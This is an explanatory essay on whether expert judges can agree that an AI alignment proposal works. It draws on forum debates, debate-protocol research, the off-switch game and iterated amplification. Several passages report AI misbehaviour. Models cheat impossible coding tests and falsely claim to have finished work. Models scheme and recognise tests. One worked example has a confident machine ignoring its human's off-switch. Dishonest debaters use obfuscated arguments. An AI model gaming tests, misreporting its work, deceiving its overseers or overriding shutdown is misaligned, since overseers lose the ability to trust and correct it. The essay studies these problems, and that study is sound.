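# Judging contested AI alignment proposals: can expert judges agree on whether a solution works?

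## The question and the 2022 prize proposal that raised it

An alignment proposal is a plan for making an advanced AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It usually includes a procedure, such as a way of training the system or supervising its work, and an argument that the procedure will still work on systems far more capable than today's. Researchers have published many such plans, and qualified people still disagree about several of the best known. Funders have wanted to offer prizes for solutions, and AI developers may have to decide whether a plan is good enough to rely on, so it matters whether a panel of experts could settle these disagreements.

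Engineers normally settle arguments about a design by building and testing it. That is hard to do with an alignment proposal because the system it is meant for does not exist yet. Developers can try the proposal on current models, but a good result is evidence about a future system only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and whether they are alike is often what is in dispute.

Some people also worry that the first serious failure could be permanent. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) argues that every complex invention has needed trial and error, which requires that people can switch off a version that goes wrong. It adds that a system pursuing almost any goal would do better at it if nobody could switch it off, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to prevent that. Two days after posting it, the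 pseudonymous author withdrew the call for a public alarm and conceded that AI built in the way the post described might not improve itself quickly. If capabilities grow slowly enough, developers may see failures while they can still correct them. How much anyone can learn by trial is therefore itself a matter of opinion, and people rely on expert judgement for what they can't learn that way.

### The offer

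On 8 April 2022, Logan Riggs proposed a scheme that would have needed such judgement on a large scale. He described it in *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place. Capability researchers work on making AI systems more able, as opposed to making them safe. Riggs built his post around another user's comment, which suggested giving the world's thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each, or $1 billion in fees, to spend three months on alignment. A solution that alignment researchers "can't shoot down" would earn a further $100 million.

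The commenter expected the researchers to make little or no progress. The benefit would be that, having tried and failed, they would be more likely to tell others that alignment is a real unsolved problem. Riggs agreed. People usually object to paying large sums for alignment work because they think the money would produce nothing good, which he called "a feature, not a bug". He wanted to be able to tell the rest of the field that its thousand smartest people had made no progress, even with $100 million on offer. He also suggested first asking people at the major AI companies whether such a failure would change their minds.

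The scheme depends on researchers accepting the judges' rejections. A researcher who thinks the judges wrongly rejected a sound plan has no reason to conclude that the problem is hard, and may believe it is solved. Several commenters raised this concern. One predicted that, by default, all thousand researchers would find reasons to think they had solved alignment without understanding what was supposed to be difficult about it. Another asked what would happen if a rejected solution looked correct to most AI researchers, and worried that many of them would then dismiss the whole problem. Riggs foresaw a different failure, in which researchers take the money, do no work and complain that nobody had specified the problem properly. He admitted that the "can't shoot down" test side-stepped the lack of an agreed definition of a solution.

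### The deadlock over the burden of proof

One reply to Riggs's post described how an argument between an entrant and a judge would probably go. The entrant says the judge can't prove the plan won't work, and the judge answers that the entrant can't prove it will. They then argue about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, is dangerous by default. Whenever one asks for more detail, the other answers that none is available because nobody has built AGI.

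The question of whether very capable AI systems are dangerous by default comes up because it determines who has the burden of proof. If building such a system normally ends badly unless someone prevents it, a plan with a gap should fail until its author closes the gap. If such systems normally turn out harmless, the critic should have to show how the harm would happen. Two people who disagree about the default can therefore reach opposite verdicts on a proposal even if they agree about every line of it.

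The missing detail hampers the judge as much as the entrant. A judge cannot point to the component that will break if nobody has designed it. The judge can only describe a kind of failure, and the entrant can reply that the finished design will avoid it, so the argument can continue indefinitely.

Experts also seem to get stuck like this, so a few months of teaching may not solve the problem. The same commenter cited the dispute between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field. They disagreed over iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for building a capable and aligned system in many repeated steps. The commenter wrote that both men knew the subject exceptionally well and still could not reconcile their views. Another commenter wrote that Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell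 appear to disagree about whether a proposal for keeping an AI's off-switch usable has already been refuted. Both reports are second-hand, but they concern people who would be obvious choices as judges.

Someone in the same discussion parodied the offer by proposing to pay a hundred alignment researchers $1 million each to explain why AI will be misaligned, with $100 million for an argument that *capability* researchers can't shoot down. The parody's author said they would probably fail this challenge and still regard alignment as a real unsolved problem. A capability researcher could likewise fail the original challenge and remain unconvinced. Both versions favour the critics, because they also decide when an objection has succeeded. Someone defending the original offer accepted that the meaning of "shoot down" was the actual problem.

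### Four ways of judging

The commenters on Riggs's post raised four ways of getting to a decision.

One commenter had seen suggestions that the grand prize should go only to a solution that both Yudkowsky and Christiano accept. The two start from different views, so a plan that satisfies both has withstood more than one sort of objection. But either of them could veto a plan, so iterated amplification would have failed this test whether or not it would have worked, because Yudkowsky did not accept it. The commenter thought the rule was better than nothing but inadequate for a thousand entrants.

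Another commenter doubted that a well-specified problem was the right approach. They proposed that the organisers pick a group of judges and that an entry win if most of the judges considered it progress. The decision would be final. To make this fair, the judges would talk to entrants before and during the three months about what they would and would not count as progress. If there were too many entrants, people who are good at predicting the judges' views could stand in for the judges.

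This rule ends the deadlock by letting the judges' vote settle the matter, so nobody has to establish who owes the proof, though a losing entrant can still think the vote was wrong. It also takes a lot of the judges' time. Spending one hour with each of a thousand entrants would take a panel about 77 hours a week for thirteen weeks. Fifty entrants would take about four hours a week, and the commenter suggested that a careful programme for the fifty most influential researchers might achieve more than a hasty one for a thousand. Stand-ins would help only if the judges' opinions are consistent enough for someone else to predict, and nobody offered evidence on whether they are.

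The organisers could replace "solve alignment" with a narrower, more clearly defined task. The usual example was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where its overseers cannot check. Riggs wished the field had more problems like it. Another commenter suggested something like the Clay prizes in mathematics, with large sums for progress on particular subproblems and MIRI as the judge. One suggested subproblem was corrigibility, a system's disposition to keep its overseers informed and let them correct it or shut it down.

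Judges and entrants have less to argue about when the task is narrower, but they can still disagree over whether anyone needs to solve it, in advance or at all, to avert a catastrophe. A sceptic could accept that an ELK prize went unclaimed for good reasons and still think this unimportant. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks, because mathematicians have settled ways of checking a proof, while alignment researchers have nothing similar for most of their questions.

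One commenter described contests that some people had sketched for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The contests had bronze, silver and gold tests of increasing difficulty, and were based partly on auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. Researchers should be able to pass the bronze test within a couple of years. The gold test would require reliably detecting a model that is trying to deceive its overseers, along with whatever else a competent civilisation would check before running a dangerously powerful system. The commenter said these contests were different from an alignment prize, but might be easier to specify. The gold test would still be hard to specify, because somebody has to decide what else to check.

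Any of these would take a lot of preparation. In *What’s an AI alignment result or product that would make sense*, a separate discussion of a possible billion-dollar prize, one contributor thought that funders would be keen if the prize were well designed. The same person expected that defining it, guiding entrants and judging the entries would all be laborious, and wanted someone to work out first what was worth rewarding. The definition would have to prevent spurious wins and make the goal as clear as possible. Those aims can conflict, because the more exactly the organisers specify a target, the easier it may be to hit it without solving the underlying problem.

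### Whether the entrants would trust the judges

The commenter who mentioned the Yudkowsky and Christiano rule thought it was not "legibly fair" enough for a thousand researchers. Even if the two judged every entry impeccably, that would not serve Riggs's purpose unless the entrants could see that they had done so. The final-vote rule met a similar doubt about whether the judges' reputation could reach a thousand people who did not already share their way of thinking. An entrant could also point out that alignment researchers have a professional interest in the problem remaining open.

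One commenter suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano act only as advisers, leaving the final decision to people whom AI researchers would find much harder to dismiss. The commenter named Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and more tentatively Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on alignment. This would probably look better to outsiders, but it is less clear that it would improve the verdicts. If the official judges simply followed their advisers, an entrant would have the same two people to distrust as before, and if they overruled them, the decision would no longer rest with those who have thought longest about the question.

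Yudkowsky is much stricter about who can judge alignment work. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, proposed hiring leading mathematicians and other exceptional people, at perhaps $5 million for a year, in the hope that they would produce useful research. He quoted Yudkowsky's objection that such recruits could not tell good alignment work from bad, and that the funders could not either unless Yudkowsky evaluated everything, which he did not have the stamina to do. Colbourn replied that somebody should at least test this. His own plan supposed that it might be enough for "a small group of core people" to accept a proof, which assumes that the group would agree. If Yudkowsky is right, very few people can judge well and everyone else has to take their word for it, which would make it very hard to persuade a thousand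 sceptics.

Another commenter on Riggs's post wondered about paying a sceptic to judge ELK entries alongside Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu. The commenter asked whether she would conclude that the problem was hard, or that the other two were strangely worried about cases that would never arise. Someone answered that a sceptic who had already thought the matter through would certainly conclude the latter, and that an undecided person could be won over more cheaply with about ten hours of honest conversation. Nobody in the discussion reported having put a sceptic on such a panel, so the first claim is a guess. There was a little more evidence for conversation. One commenter claimed to have won over a couple of sceptical friends in talks spread over a decade, and another said that they had convinced people who had not yet declared themselves sceptics.

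### Three verdicts

The suggestions also differed in what the judges would decide. The majority would decide whether an entry was progress. The $100 million depended on alignment researchers failing to find a flaw. Yudkowsky and Christiano would have to agree that someone had solved alignment. These are claims about different things, though people often treat them as stricter and looser versions of one verdict.

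A judge who says "this is progress" is comparing an entry with what people knew before. A plan that fails can still be progress, for example if it fails in a new and instructive way. Judges can therefore agree that an entry is progress while disagreeing about whether its plan would work.

The value of the verdict "no flaw has been found" depends on who looked, for how long and how hard. A plan may survive because it is sound, because it is too vague to attack, or because the critics ran out of time. As a made-up example, suppose that 5 percent of the plans submitted are sound, that judges never reject a sound one, and that they catch the flaw in 80 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 plans, the 50 sound ones survive and so do 190 unsound ones, so a surviving plan has about a 21 percent chance of being sound. If the judges catch 95 percent of the flawed plans, the chance rises to about 51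 percent. Nobody knows the real rates for alignment proposals.

A judge who says a proposal works is predicting how a future system will behave. That prediction needs an argument that covers a machine nobody has built, and the deadlock over the burden of proof is most harmful for this kind of claim. Judges may also never be able to give that verdict. One commenter on Riggs's post said that alignment has no clear-cut resolution and will be an incremental process like cybersecurity, where defenders keep fixing weaknesses and never finish. On that view, judges could recognise progress for decades without declaring the problem solved.

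Some of these verdicts do more harm than others when they are wrong. A funder loses some money if judges wrongly call something progress, but if they wrongly say that a plan works, a developer may rely on it and build a dangerous system.

The original offer treated two of the verdicts as one. Riggs hoped to announce that a thousand leading researchers "couldn't make headway", which is a claim about progress. The $100 million test would have shown only whether any of them had produced a complete solution that the critics could not fault, so a researcher could have made real headway in three months and won nothing.

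## Why qualified experts can disagree about whether a proposal works

Experts reliably agree about some kinds of question and argue about others for decades. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, so people can check the result and experts agree about it. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done well.

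Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. People can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exact rules for deciding. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the aether, the medium through which most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed and been wrong, so agreement among judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

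### Proxies and missing feedback

Judging an alignment proposal is imprecise because nobody can directly measure the property they care about. A developer can't safely put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead measure proxies that they hope are related to that property. They test models for honesty, look for warning signs inside them, try to provoke bad behaviour, and test techniques on weaker models.

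Two experts can accept the same experimental result and still draw different conclusions. Suppose a new training method cuts the rate at which a model lies in a test from 20 percent to 1 percent. One judge concludes that the method makes models more honest. Another suspects that the model has learned to recognise the test. More experiments might show which judge is right about this model, but the judges would still have to decide whether the same is true of a much more capable one.

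Science has often recovered from bad judgement because people built on wrong ideas, saw them fail and revised them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where testing is harder. They think alignment is worse off than either, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

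### Adding up evidence that overlaps

Even if every study is sound, somebody has to combine them into an overall judgement of how safe a system is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the papers are independent, together they are strong evidence. But they may all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do, in which case they could all be misleading for the same reason.

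In a hypothetical case where each of ten papers independently has a 20 percent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If the 20 percent is instead the chance that an assumption they all depend on is false, the chance that all ten mislead is one in five. A reviewer who reads the papers separately may find nothing wrong with any of them and still end up far too confident.

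Some of this overlap is easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Other dependencies involve a whole group of papers, and a reviewer who compares papers two at a time will miss them. Dependencies can also appear suddenly if a new model gains an ability that many earlier studies had ruled out. A reviewer could keep the problem manageable by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever picked them. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, have proposed mapping the dependencies in a network of probabilities. That would at least let judges see where they disagree, though someone would still have to estimate the probabilities.

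Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on plans to have AI systems do alignment research, where they expect errors to be harder to find. Developers train models to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Models also make mistakes that people don't look for. For example, a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they may produce more work than anyone can check carefully. Eventually their proposals may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

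The paper cites developers' own figures to show that models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These figures cover only errors that somebody caught. The paper also gives reasons to expect undetected errors, but it doesn't estimate how common they are, which would be difficult because such errors are hard to detect.

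### Which alignment research people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about a large part of the field. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score has improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. He includes mathematics here because people have strong methods for checking it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, neither experiments nor formal methods help much when someone has to judge the work, so people can only think about it and argue.

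Einstein's theory of relativity required very original thought, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Carlsmith is optimistic about normal science because biologists and physicists have made clear progress, and recognised experts agree about much of it. A lot of alignment research resembles their work, and in some ways the experiments are easier. Researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a model much more freely than neuroscientists can with a brain, and they can run experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith also expects companies that want to automate biology or other sciences to work on the same evaluation problems, since they too will need to know whether an AI system's research is any good.

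He is much more pessimistic about conceptual research. He thinks careful argument gives some signal, but people in conceptual fields disagree widely and for a long time. He puts the early papers on iterated amplification, debate and eliciting latent knowledge in this category, so people are worst at judging the kind of research that a prize panel would most want to evaluate.

Carlsmith notes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. If the same is true of alignment researchers, a panel's judgment that an entry makes progress deserves more trust than its judgment that a plan would work.

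Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experimental results into an accurate estimate of risk. They differ more over how much difficult judgement is left once the experiments are done. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human experts without any major conceptual advance that they couldn't test. Bowkis and colleagues think that even routine experiments involve many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read the results.

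Researchers can now run experiments on some claims about deceptive models that they could once only argue about. So a panel that can't settle a question today might settle it later, but that only helps if the developers can wait.

### Leike's optimism and the reply to it

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem, though unsolved, increasingly looks solvable. Much of his evidence comes from automated auditing. An auditing model sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025. Leike also reports that some fairly simple additions to the training data cut harmful actions by models working as agents to roughly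 zero.

He calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure available, and says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what current models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, similarly describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, though it still considers the larger problem unsolved, as its title states.

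Leike thinks researchers can avoid aligning a superhuman system themselves by building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They could understand what the model was doing because it would work at a human level in their own field. He argues that if people can work out how to align a more powerful system, such a model could too.

Alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, and Leike admits that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. He thinks there are ways around this difficulty. Researchers have made progress measurable in several areas, for example with "performance gap recovered". This measure takes the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, and gives the share of that gap that the strong model closes when it learns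 only from the weak supervisor. If models lack research taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, developers could train them on examples of it. They could also let the models try many ideas, keep the interesting findings and replicate them several times. Leike adds that decisions about taste take up only a small part of his team's working time.

In a comment on the essay, Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that this would stop working if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research. Replication would not help much if every copy misread the result in the same way. Pfau also doubted that anyone could isolate and check the fuzzy judgements, since a model makes dozens of them just in writing the code for a project. He expected the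 errors to become more common as models take on work for which people can't supply good examples.

Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice and correct for shared errors. He thought most of the small judgement calls didn't matter much, and that developers could collect examples from alignment researchers as long as the models worked at a human level. Pfau answered that a model reading and producing many papers' worth of research in a week would develop a sense of what was promising that it couldn't explain. Its overseers would then have to trust it or give up much of the speed. Another commenter objected that researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered, but it doesn't reflect the hard thing they want to study.

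Neither side had an experiment that could settle the disagreement. Leike's answer depends on human reviewers noticing the shared errors, but Pfau's objection is strongest for errors they would miss. The share of time spent on taste is also weak evidence, because an hour spent choosing a direction can determine a year of work.

### Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Besides lacking evidence, judges can be unable to evaluate an argument even when they can see all of it. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found this problem while testing debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges. The debaters break a complicated claim into simpler ones and narrow their dispute to one that the judge can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that they do this because an argument written out so that a human could check every step may be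 too long even for an AI to produce.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) used people as both debaters and judges. They stopped several dishonest tactics by changing the rules, for example by letting a debater cross-examine an opponent who kept changing the meaning of a statement. But they did not stop one tactic, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

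Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. An honest debater uses a reliable test to show that the number has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and finding them is far beyond anyone's computing power. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. They had more trouble telling honest and dishonest arguments apart on physics questions, such as those about an iceberg and a train on a circular track.

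Someone can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. They start with the answer they have to defend and choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

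If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the argument looks just like a sound one. The critic says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and the defender says that nobody has found one. They are stuck even though they have all the details, whereas in the dispute over the burden of proof on Riggs's post, the entrant and the judge were stuck because nobody had worked out the details of the plan.

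Judges would accept many bad arguments if the critic had to point to the error, but they would throw out good ones if they rejected every argument that might contain a hidden error. Honest arguments in these debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano show two that had about 30 steps each with less than half written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side on an individual step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

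They also point out that an expert can often be justifiably 90 percent confident of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. The expert may rely on concepts and instincts that come from long experience. A judge on any panel could therefore be right to reject an alignment proposal but unable to show its author why. To an outsider, that judge would look the same as one who is simply prejudiced against the plan.

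### Later answers to the problem

Researchers have since designed debates that handle some of these arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between two AIs, a prover and an estimator. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it says is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI can find the flaw in a bad argument, the prover can't reliably say where the estimator has gone wrong, so it loses on average even though the estimator hasn't pointed to the flaw.

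The method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can count on winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable where people's judgements are imprecise. Their work also includes an example of experts dealing with a precise question. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error, as a footnote in the published version explains. Mathematicians can miss an error in a proof, but they usually agree about it once someone points it out.

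*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems. The critic can either dispute one of the smaller claims or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the argument's author loses. Suppose the judge will accept a claim if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and the argument's author says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least one sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those the author counts as support, must be wrongly counted. A critic who makes ten independent random picks from the supposedly supportive papers would find at least one of these about 94 percent of the time.

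If the author instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper changes the result, and the critic may have to check all 50. The new rule lets the critic reject this argument as too sensitive. Li and colleagues improve on the earlier guarantee by making honesty the best strategy on each question, not just on average. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better on this class of problems if it treats the human judge as a black box that only answers questions.

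This helps with arguments that have more support than they need, but an alignment proposal may not be one of them. If its safety depends on ten conditions all holding, one failure makes it unsafe. A strict judge could reject it as fragile even if all ten are true, while another might accept it after checking each condition. Both judges would understand the plan but disagree about how much risk of a hidden error to accept.

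Bowkis and colleagues also object that such methods assume a person can judge the smallest claims correctly, when in alignment some of those claims will still be hard questions on which experts differ. The one in four chance is of picking a bad paper, which the judge must still recognise as bad. If all the papers share a false assumption that the judge also holds, picking more of them won't help.

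### The off-switch game

Experts sometimes still disagree when they all accept a short, correct proof. One example is the dispute between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky about off-switches, which came up in the discussion of Riggs's post. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published *The Off-Switch Game*, which uses a simple mathematical model to study when a machine that a human can switch off would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

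The machine can take an action whose value to the human is U. It is designed to maximize value to the human, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It can act immediately, which has an expected value of E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human's decision. In the simplest version, the human knows U and is perfectly rational, so she allows the action if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative. Deferring is then worth E[max(U,0)], because switching the machine off replaces every negative value with 0.

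Whatever U turns out to be, max(U,0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring therefore never has a lower expected value for the machine than acting at once or switching itself off. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the best option is to leave the decision to the human.

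Russell builds on this in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes that machines' only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that they should start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. His example is a machine that might book a hotel for its owner. It assigns equal probability to every value the booking could have for her from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60 percent chance that she will like the plan, and its average value if she does is 30. Russell argues that the machine therefore has a reason to let her switch it off, as long as it isn't certain that its next action is what she would want.

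Yudkowsky objects that once the machine has learned everything it can from people, it no longer has a reason to defer to them. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine becomes certain that U is +10, for example, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by asking.

The advantage of deferring may disappear earlier if people sometimes make mistakes. In the first example, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off if she is wrong less than about 43 percent of the time. If the machine is instead 90 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so deferring is better only if she is wrong less than about 18 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the limit is about 2 percent. If a machine this confident estimates that she makes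 mistakes 5 percent of the time, its expected payoff is higher if it ignores her.

Whether this is dangerous depends on whether the machine's confidence is justified. A supporter of Russell can say that a machine which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs the same supervision, and that designers should make sure it doesn't become certain too easily. A critic will reply that people most need an off-switch when the machine has learned the wrong thing. If the true value in the last case is −20, the machine is 99 percent sure of something false, and it acts against the one person who could have stopped it. Its calculations are correct, but its designers gave it a poor way of inferring values from behaviour, and more observations of the same kind might only make it more confident.

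Both sides can accept the inequality and every number above. They disagree about whether designers could give a very capable machine a sound enough way of learning human values, and whether it would stay uncertain for as long as people needed it to. Any mathematician could check the proof in a few minutes, but answering these questions means predicting how a machine that nobody has designed would interpret human behaviour.

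## The arguments between Christiano and Yudkowsky over iterated amplification

Unlike the off-switch game, iterated amplification has no finished proof to argue about, and Christiano was still working out parts of it when he and Yudkowsky debated it publicly in 2018. Yudkowsky wrote his objections that March, and MIRI posted them in May, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs, as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018). About six weeks later, Alex Zhu published *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which explains the plan. Christiano had asked him to correct serious errors in earlier drafts, and endorsed the final version as a reasonable account of his views. Yudkowsky wrote a long comment on the FAQ, and he and Christiano continued their argument in the comments.

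### How the plan works

Christiano wants developers to be able to build AI assistants that can compete with unaligned AI and that only ever try to help the people they work for. As Zhu explains, such an assistant would help people prevent a nuclear war or settle what they ought to value, faster and more cheaply than they could alone, but it would not do those things for them.

Developers can train a model by rewarding the work they approve of, but this goes wrong once they can't tell good work from bad. Iterated amplification is meant to keep the supervisor more capable than the model. It proceeds in rounds of two steps, starting with a human, H, and a first model, A[0], which is too limited to do anything dangerous that H would fail to recognise.

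In the first step, amplification, a human, H, takes a question that is too hard for H or the current model, A[n], to answer alone. H splits it into easier questions, gives them to many copies of A[n] and combines the answers. This team, written Amplify(H, A[n]), can do more than A[n] but is slow and expensive to run. In the second step, distillation, developers train a new model, A[n+1], to do what the team does, but faster. H then starts the next round with copies of A[n+1].

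Some tasks split more easily than people expect. H could split a hard mathematical problem by asking one copy to list possible approaches and others to try them, and each copy could split its own task again. Zhu argues that a large enough tree of people working like this could do the thinking of any company, or of a whole economy.

The argument that the models stay aligned resembles a proof by induction. Suppose A[n] is aligned. A team of H and copies of A[n] should then be aligned too, and it is more capable than the model it trains. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward and one step back, so A[n+1] is more capable than A[n] but much less capable than the team. The team can therefore inspect the new model's work and reasoning, and catch anything subversive. If the team does this, A[n+1] is aligned and the argument repeats. Yudkowsky doubted all three assumptions the argument needs: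 that the first model is aligned, that putting copies together doesn't create a misaligned whole, and that training doesn't create a misaligned model.

Zhu explains that copying the team before it mostly gets a new model started, and is not the whole of its training, as many people believe. The team also rewards the model for work it approves of, questions the model about its reasons, and searches for situations that would tempt it to misbehave. A full inspection takes too many resources to do every time, so the team inspects at random and imposes a severe penalty if it finds anything wrong.

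### Adding up a list

A made-up example shows how the rounds fit together and how errors can build up. The task is to add up 2^n numbers. A[0] can only read back one number. To add two numbers, H gives one to each of two copies of A[0] and adds their answers, and developers train A[1] to do the same. To add four, H gives half the list to each of two copies of A[1] and adds the two subtotals, and developers train A[2] to do that. By the eighth round, the model can add up 256 numbers, although H has never had to add more than two at a time.

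Now suppose that each new model has a 1 percent chance of getting its own addition wrong, that these errors are independent, and that nobody checks anything. A[n] gives the right total only if both subtotals are right and it makes no new mistake, so its accuracy p(n) is 0.99 × p(n−1)². Since p(0) is 1, this works out as

p(n) = 0.99^(2^n − 1),

because adding 2^n numbers in pairs takes 2^n − 1 additions. The accuracy is about 97 percent for four numbers, 73 percent for 32 (n = 5) and 8 percent for 256 (n = 8).

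A[8] does much better if H checks the answers. If H gives each half of the list to three copies and accepts an answer that at least two of them give, A[8] is right about 98.9 percent of the time. Christiano calls this kind of method reliability amplification, because a group of agents who are each right only, say, 80 percent of the time can together be right almost always. But the calculation assumes that the copies make different mistakes, and copies of one model may share blind spots.

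None of this settles the dispute, because the model in the example is only bad at arithmetic. Christiano expects many such errors. He wrote that the imitations would "mess up all over the place", and that he wanted to arrange things so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". He denies that misalignment must accumulate as errors do. He thinks a system becomes misaligned when something in it is optimising for the wrong result, which a simple mistake doesn't cause.

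A commenter on the critique replied that of course there is pressure towards misalignment, since even people who hire others to act for them have this problem. Christiano answered that he was trying to remove the pressure and had never claimed to have done it. He said he was still struggling with several sources of it: people in the system might deliberately optimise for something to stay competitive, ideas might spread through the group because they were good at spreading, and a harmful goal might occasionally arise in an individual's reasoning.

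### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Yudkowsky's first objection starts from the premise that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned, which he expected Christiano to accept. He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules well enough to produce fluent Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. That person can't express a preference about what to order in a restaurant, because they don't know which symbols are about food. In the same way, a team of good people can't steer a system towards good ends if none of them understands what it is doing.

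Christiano once asked Yudkowsky to name something that iterated amplification could never achieve. Yudkowsky proposed a team of agents that each run for at most one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic but can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how such a team could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks that uses the error's curvature as well as its slope. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain it to someone without real mathematics, whereas acceleration gives most people some idea of a second derivative. He thought the team could invent the method only by carrying out the steps of some larger program without understanding them, and that none of its members could then tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

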